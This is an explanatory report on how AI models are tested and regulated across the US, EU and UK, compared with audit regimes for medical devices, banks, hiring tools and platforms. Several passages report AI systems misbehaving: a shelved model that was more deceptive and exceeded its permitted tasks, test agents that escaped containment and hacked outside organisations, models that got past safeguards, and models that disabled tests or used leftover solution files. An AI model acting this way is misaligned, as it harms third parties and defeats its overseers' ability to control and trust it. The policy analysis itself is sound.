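CAISI, the government's AI testing centre within NIST, does some of its work in public. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and its newest name, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for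 public transparency about the tests.

CAISI can test models with downloadable weights without their developer's permission. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), NIST compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek models, so CAISI could warn users but not prevent the release.

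In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop reports that they generally answered about half of the questions correctly, with the best at roughly 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. Scale withheld the questions but published the overall results.

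Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. DualChem has no limit above which a model is too dangerous to release, so officials would have to choose one.

### California and New York

The two main state laws on frontier models rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model described above would therefore be a systemic-risk model in the EU but not a frontier model in California. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

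SB 53 requires a large developer in California to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. By the time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require the developer to hire outside evaluators, and it sets no score that a model must reach.

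After release, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including models the public can't yet use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's published framework.

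The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

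The two laws differ most clearly in reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before release, developers have much the same duties under both laws. They test their own models in their own way and tell the public what they did.

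Congress could override both. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK has no law of this kind, but its government employs a large team to test frontier models. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users can bypass their safeguards. Developers give the institute access voluntarily. It can't demand access to a model or stop a release, and it doesn't certify models as safe.

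In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before release, and published reports on both. The institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models and had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Such findings are most useful before release, when developers can still strengthen the safeguards, but the institute depends on developers to give it time to test before then.

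### The duties side by side

The table shows these arrangements as of December 2026. Only the EU and state rows contain legal duties, though signing the EU's Code is voluntary.

| Rules or programme | Before release | After release | Who checks | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Evaluate the model, test it adversarially, normally use outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office | Monitor the model, update the report, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The provider and outside evaluators; the AI Office can demand information and run its own tests | Summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
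| US: framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model; classified cyber benchmarks | None in the order | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | No |
| US: CAISI | Voluntary tests under agreements with developers | Tests of released models | CAISI, sometimes with companies such as Scale | Some |
| California: SB 53 | Publish a framework and, by release, a report on risk assessments | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | The developer; the state receives reports and can seek penalties | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions; incident reports are confidential |
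| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer; a state office oversees compliance | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Voluntary tests | Further voluntary tests | The institute | Selected reports |

The developer does most of the checking before release in every row except the government testing programmes. Governments receive the results, and in the EU they can test the model again, but none of these rules requires a developer to wait for official approval.

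### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A developer's own tests can nevertheless stop a release. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

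These were faults of behaviour, which a benchmark of ability alone would probably have missed, because a model can be excellent at programming and still do things its user has forbidden. The case is good evidence that testing before release can change a commercial decision, even late and at considerable cost to the company. It is weaker evidence that such testing is reliable, because OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, and outsiders can't tell how narrowly its other models passed. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

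OpenAI has also made its internal procedure more formal, and described the changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Teams now write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to internal use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

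A safety case requires more than a list of scores. If it includes the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, reviewers can ask what evidence supports the claim and what would happen if it were wrong. OpenAI had a practical reason to ask, having paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without a live connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No law in the table requires OpenAI's two-stage review, so the company could relax it.

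### Harm that came before release

A check before public release comes too late if the model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened at two companies in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

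OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, days before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* called the incident the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to the developers of the most advanced models cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

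Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model likewise excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the two incidents because both happened during tests.

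*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's plans offer a different reading. They think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use, and a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will belong to the most advanced class. These rules would achieve little if the Act ignored everything before release.

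Article 2(8) also has an exception, because it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the exception seems to describe tests that a developer plans to run there, and an escape does not easily fit that description. A better question for the Commission may be whether the models in the tests were already on the market. If so, the exclusion for work before release would be much harder to invoke. If not, the Commission would probably have to show that the companies' wider risk assessment was inadequate, rather than treat the test itself as the breach.

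Timing could cause another difficulty, because the duties in Article 55 applied when OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until August. The companies might argue that the Commission can't punish conduct before 2 August, although it would be easier to pursue a weakness in their risk assessment that continued after that date.

The state laws may not cover the incidents either. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and hacking a company may cause neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer would still have to include any catastrophic risk from internal use in its regular summaries to the state.

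Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The implementing rules let the Commission use its powers to request information and evaluate models before it opens proceedings.

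## What has happened where medical, banking, hiring and platform rules already require such checks?

The EU's AI rules are too new to show whether companies will carry out the checks or whether the checks will find anything. Rules for medical devices, banks, hiring tools and online platforms are older. In each field, regulators require or recommend checks both before and after a system goes into use, and in most fields outsiders have counted the results.

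### Clearing a medical device and changing it later

To sell an AI tool for finding fractures on X-rays in the US, a manufacturer normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this procedure doesn't require prospective human testing, in which researchers follow new patients as doctors use the device. A manufacturer may instead run the tool on old X-rays with known diagnoses, which is much like running a benchmark. Some devices reach hospitals with no reported clinical validation.

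If the manufacturer later retrains the tool, the change may require a new application. To avoid this, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. Once the FDA has authorised the changes in the plan, the manufacturer can make them without applying again, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

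The fracture tool's manufacturer might plan to retrain it every year on images from new models of X-ray machine. The plan could require a test on 2,000 images and allow the new version into hospitals only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. The manufacturer would also consider in the plan whether retraining might make the tool worse on older machines. The FDA has to accept the plan's limits in advance. The EU AI Act has a similar rule on changes agreed in advance, but it lets the provider of a hiring tool approve its own plan.

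A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the tool, but it doesn't show what happens when a hospital buys a different machine or starts to treat older patients. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and a serious fault can lead to a recall. These duties begin when somebody notices a problem. If the tool gradually misses more fractures, each miss may look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody may report a malfunction.

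The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective testing or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what metrics people use to monitor devices in hospitals, where the data come from, and what triggers a closer look. It accepted answers until 1 December 2025 and stressed that it was not proposing a policy change. Such basic questions suggest that the FDA did not yet have a standard monitoring method that it could ask manufacturers to follow.

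### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case from 2021 shows how far a tool's performance in a hospital can fall below its developer's figures. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The FDA had not cleared the model, so the case tests the developer's figures rather than the clearance procedure.

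In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

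With the threshold for alerting staff set within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 843 of those roughly 6,900 alerts were for patients with sepsis, so about seven out of eight were false alarms.

The researchers worked from old records, so a hospital could have run the same test before it switched the alerts on. People often cite this case as an argument for monitoring after release, but a test on Michigan's patients would have shown at either stage that Epic's figures were a poor guide to them. The model was not unusual in doing worse than expected. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review in the journal *Healthcare* which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before release frequently perform worse in varied hospital settings.

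### What the recalls show

In the broadest count of what happens to AI devices after clearance, Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events, far more than any other type of fault. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

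Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices. The average recalled device had three recall events, so a few devices with many events could raise this figure considerably. Most devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year.

In the same study, recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with 1.9 for those that manufacturers had tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. These averages support some validation over none, but do not suggest that a prospective trial prevents more recalls than a test on existing data. After adjusting for the year of clearance, medical specialty and type of manufacturer, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation.

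Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference between companies. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on the stock market, which they think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. The difference could also arise because listed companies sell more units, so more doctors have a chance to discover a fault.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The number of corrections is probably higher, because the study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Recalls are also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Each one means that a fault reached hospitals and that somebody found it, so a device with no recalls may be reliable or may have had less scrutiny. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that expire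 unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let a device reach patients early and still give its manufacturer a strong reason to measure how the device performs.

### How banks check their models

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before the current interest in AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of these models, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as the three core elements of validation under that guidance. In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps all three elements.

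Before a bank uses a model that predicts how many borrowers will fail to repay, experts examine the model's assumptions and data and the tests its developers ran, for instance on loans from a period they did not use to build it. The Federal Reserve wants these experts, who can be the bank's own staff, to provide "effective challenge". This means that they need the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to do so honestly, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

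Once the model is in use, outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, and 300 did, the bank would probably need to adjust or rebuild the model. That result takes a year, so in the meantime staff carry out ongoing monitoring, looking for changes in the economy, the bank's products or its customers that could make the predictions unreliable. The guidance sets no interval for this monitoring. It allows a bank to use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

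The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. A vendor may refuse to share its code or data, which makes it hard to judge how the model works. The bank can still compare the model's predictions with actual defaults, because it knows which of its customers repaid. It may therefore be able to check a model in use even if it could not fully examine the model beforehand.

Of the four fields, banking has the most complete written cycle of checks, but the 2026 guidance is explicitly voluntary. A bank that ignores it will face no "supervisory criticism" for that reason alone, although regulators can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version had no such threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

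The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but it would not cover an agent that reads the applicant's documents and recommends a decision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. It also withdraws the OCC's examiner handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

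It is hard to judge how well these checks have worked, because bank examiners' findings are confidential. The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience as one reason for the revision, but they don't report how many models failed validation or how many errors monitoring caught. The checks may well have saved banks from large losses, but outsiders can't verify this.

### New York's yearly bias audit

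Hiring has a much more public record. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, and enforcement began in July 2023. An independent auditor must check such a tool for bias before an employer first uses it, and at least once a year while it remains in use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

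Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. They divide the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

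Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. However, the published figure might help a rejected candidate who sues under another law.

Some tools score each candidate and leave the employer to decide how high a score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two rates is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit wouldn't show this.

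Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 20 women had applied in the first example without stating their sex. The women's impact ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected all 20, since it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and 1 if it advanced all 20. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that the impact ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. Applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, but the share was still 28% when the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants.

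### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

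The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer would need an audit if it gave the score 40% of the weight in a decision and a test and an interview 30% each, but not if it gave the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and they don't have to explain the decision to anyone. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

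The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring employers to record why they consider a tool exempt. The EU AI Act places a similar requirement on providers that claim their system is not high-risk.

The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. *Null Compliance* reports that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer may prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence that candidates could use against it in court.

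Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because one audit can contain many ratios and the 53% includes any audit with a single low one. The evidence was often poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and some auditors who lacked real data used artificial data, including scores from a random number generator. An employer could also rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same tool, so its audit might include few of its own candidates.

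The audits did not reliably continue either. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed an audit. Others replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

### Who checked the auditors

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

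The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had difficulty making them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department therefore couldn't treat a small number of complaints as evidence that employers were following the law.

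The department's choice of companies also weakened its review. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and a check on whether employers repeat their audits each year. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement, although they work for DCI Consulting, which carries out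 these audits and benefits when employers take them seriously. The department is still unlikely to find an employer that quietly ignores the law unless it searches for violations itself.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under Article 37, they must also pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they comply with the Act, and publish the auditor's report. The European Commission supervises the companies and can fine them.

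The first 19 companies published their reports at the end of 2024. KPMG, an accounting firm that conducts some of these audits, counted negative overall opinions for all of them except Wikipedia. In the second round a year later, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published by early December received negative opinions, according to the IT-audit magazine Compact (2026). Of the other two, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

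A single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so these totals are a poor measure of how much was wrong. KPMG (2026) compared conclusions on individual obligations, which were much more favorable. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments, so these figures seem to leave out the obligations on which auditors refused to give an opinion.

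Those refusals covered some of the most important duties. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. The Commission was already investigating Facebook, and the auditors argued that its investigation might produce evidence they did not have. Holznagel objects that the Act contains no exception for ongoing investigations, and that an audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a breach. FTI Consulting did examine X's risk assessment during a Commission investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective one. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) shows that X was the only company in the first round to receive a negative opinion on these duties. Four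 others, all under investigation, received no opinion.

Auditors also avoided deciding what the law requires. The Act tells platforms to act on certain matters "without undue delay" but doesn't always give a number of hours. Ernst & Young agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not interpret the law, and used Meta's definitions where they existed. Meta defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for decisions on users' complaints. Such an audit can establish whether Facebook met its own deadline, but not whether 72 hours is soon enough to comply with the Act. Chapman (2025) argues that without shared standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms.

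The gap was widest for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see. Auditors must have the skills to audit algorithms, and platforms must give them the data, but Ernst & Young, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. Ernst & Young examined the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender to check that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. It did not make a clear judgement of its own on whether the recommender caused harm.

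The Commission takes a more favorable view. One of its officials told the news service MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success, with many companies already correcting their own faults. Holznagel also sees some value in the reports because they reveal previously undisclosed company rules. Both views are reasonable, since the audits seem to have worked for specific duties, such as confirming that Facebook had received a user's report, but were much weaker on the risks that led the EU to regulate large platforms separately.

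### What the four records support

| Field | Before use | In use | Who checks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | FDA clearance, usually without a prospective trial | Reports of harm and malfunctions; recalls | Manufacturer and FDA | 60 of 950 AI devices recalled |
| Banking, US | Validation, except in urgent cases | Monitoring and comparison with outcomes, at intervals the bank chooses | Bank's own or outside experts; bank examiners | Confidential |
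| Hiring, New York City | Independent bias audit | New audit every year | Outside auditor and city department | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
| Large platforms, EU | Risk assessment before critical new features | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Platform, audit firm and Commission | Negative overall opinions for 18 of 19 platforms in 2024 and 19 of 21 in 2025 |

Companies mostly complied when the regulator knew who the requirement applied to. The European Commission publishes the names of the platforms that need an audit, so a missing report is easy to notice. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring tools, and it left them to decide whether they needed an audit. The EU AI Act should do better here, since providers will have to register their high-risk hiring tools.

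New York's law went largely unenforced during its first two years, and platforms' recommender systems likewise received little independent scrutiny in practice. The banking guidance differs because it is no longer presented as imposing a duty. Medical device manufacturers did recall faulty products, but in late 2025 the FDA was still asking how to measure an AI device's performance between such failures.

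There is much less evidence on whether the checks reduced harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether New York's law has reduced or increased hiring discrimination, because they don't know which employers use the tools. The recalls are the clearest sign of a practical effect, since they led manufacturers to act on devices hospitals were already using.

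## How is a benchmark evaluation run, and what can its score prove?

Most of the rules described so far require companies to test their systems but don't specify how. NIST addressed part of this gap in January 2026 with a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The draft divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at AI developers, at companies that use AI, and at outside evaluators.

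NIST accepted comments until 31 March, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November it opened a separate draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task.

Suppose a country required any AI assistant that gives tax advice to answer at least 75% of questions correctly, and a company tested its assistant on 198 questions. None of the laws described above contains such a threshold, but the test length is realistic, since GPQA-Diamond, a well-known benchmark of difficult science questions, also has 198.

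### Choosing the objective and the benchmark

The evaluator first has to decide what the test is for. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". A tax authority might care about the assistant's average accuracy, or about the rare answer that costs a taxpayer thousands. The same 198 answers could look good on average accuracy and terrible on worst-case errors.

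A second guide, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators. Under this guide, evaluators define precisely what they want to measure, state what they leave out, and measure each skill separately. For example, a tax question may require both knowledge of the law and arithmetic, so if the assistant gets it wrong, a single score won't show which skill it lacks.

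The evaluator then looks for a suitable benchmark. NAAIMES advises reading some of the questions by hand and checking how others built and validated the test. A test so easy that every model scores 97% can't distinguish between them. Human scores help show how strict a threshold is. A threshold of 75% is demanding if qualified tax advisers average 70% on the same questions, but lax if they average 98%. The evaluator also needs to check whether the model saw the questions in training and whether they measure the intended skill at all. Both checks are difficult and have their own research literature.

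If no public benchmark fits, the company may have to write one. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft describes a four-stage method for building customised assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A test made from real taxpayers' questions would suit the assistant better than a general exam, but the company would have no published scores to compare with its own.

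Automated marking also affects which questions evaluators choose. A computer can easily check that the tax due is $4,310, but it can't as easily mark an explanation of why a taxpayer can't claim a deduction. NAAIMES warns that evaluators may gradually favour questions a machine can score, and recommends that they decide deliberately whether to automate the marking.

### Settings that change the result

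Next, the evaluator sets the protocol, which covers how to present the questions, what the model may use to answer them, and how to score the answers. Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that stopped responding, yet failed when someone reworded the same request. A prompt might also lead the tax assistant to refuse to give advice, which an automatic marker would probably count as a wrong answer.

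Evaluators therefore adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, which NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. The network wants them to mark every model by the same criteria, but lets them vary the prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. This helps when a government asks whether a model could help with a cyberattack, since an attacker would also look for the best prompt. For the tax assistant, the evaluator should use the prompt that the company will deploy, because taxpayers won't improve it.

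Tools cause a similar difficulty. With a calculator, the assistant will make fewer arithmetic mistakes. With internet access, it can read the current tax rules, but it might also find the benchmark's answers online. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it. But if the finished assistant will search the web, a test without search would underestimate it, so the evaluator would do better to leave search on and check the logs for copied answers.

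Evaluators should also record how much reasoning they let the model do before it answers, since more reasoning usually improves the score and raises the cost. They need to know who ran the model, because providers may serve the same model with different limits or in a compressed form. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary between runs.

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these settings. Suppose the evaluator asks each question five times. The table shows the scores of two models that are both right 60% of the time. The first has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently at each attempt. The second always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and misses the rest.

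| A question counts as correct if | 60% chance on every question | Same 60% always right |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all five attempts | 60% | 60% |
| At least three attempts are right | 68% | 60% |
| At least one attempt is right | 99% | 60% |
| All five attempts are right | 8% | 60% |

Developers call the rule in the third row pass@5. It suits a hacker who can try five times and see which attempt worked. A taxpayer usually asks once and can't tell whether the answer is right, so the average is the fairer measure of the tax assistant. A company that reported 99% under pass@5 would mislead the tax authority, even though the figure would be accurate.

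The two models also need different fixes. The company could find the questions that the second model always misses and send them to a human adviser, but it couldn't predict the first model's mistakes. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently. The results still support their request that NIST treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft instead mainly presents the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

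### Who marks the answers

When a program can't check an answer, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes can decide whether a system passes. If a judge never rejects a right answer but accepts one wrong answer in ten, an assistant whose true accuracy is 74% will score 76.6%, because 10% of the 26% it got wrong will count as right. NAAIMES therefore recommends comparing the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

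The benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. The Princeton researchers found some in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The errors particularly distorted predictability scores, which measure whether agents can predict their own success, because an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, these scores improved for almost every agent.

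Such problems are easier to find if evaluators first run the model on a few questions and read the transcripts. Answers marked wrong may be correct but in the wrong format. High scores also need checking, since models sometimes find solution files that testers left behind or disable the tests they were supposed to pass. If a score is far from the one the developer published, the evaluator may have set up the model badly.

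### An 80% score and a 75% threshold

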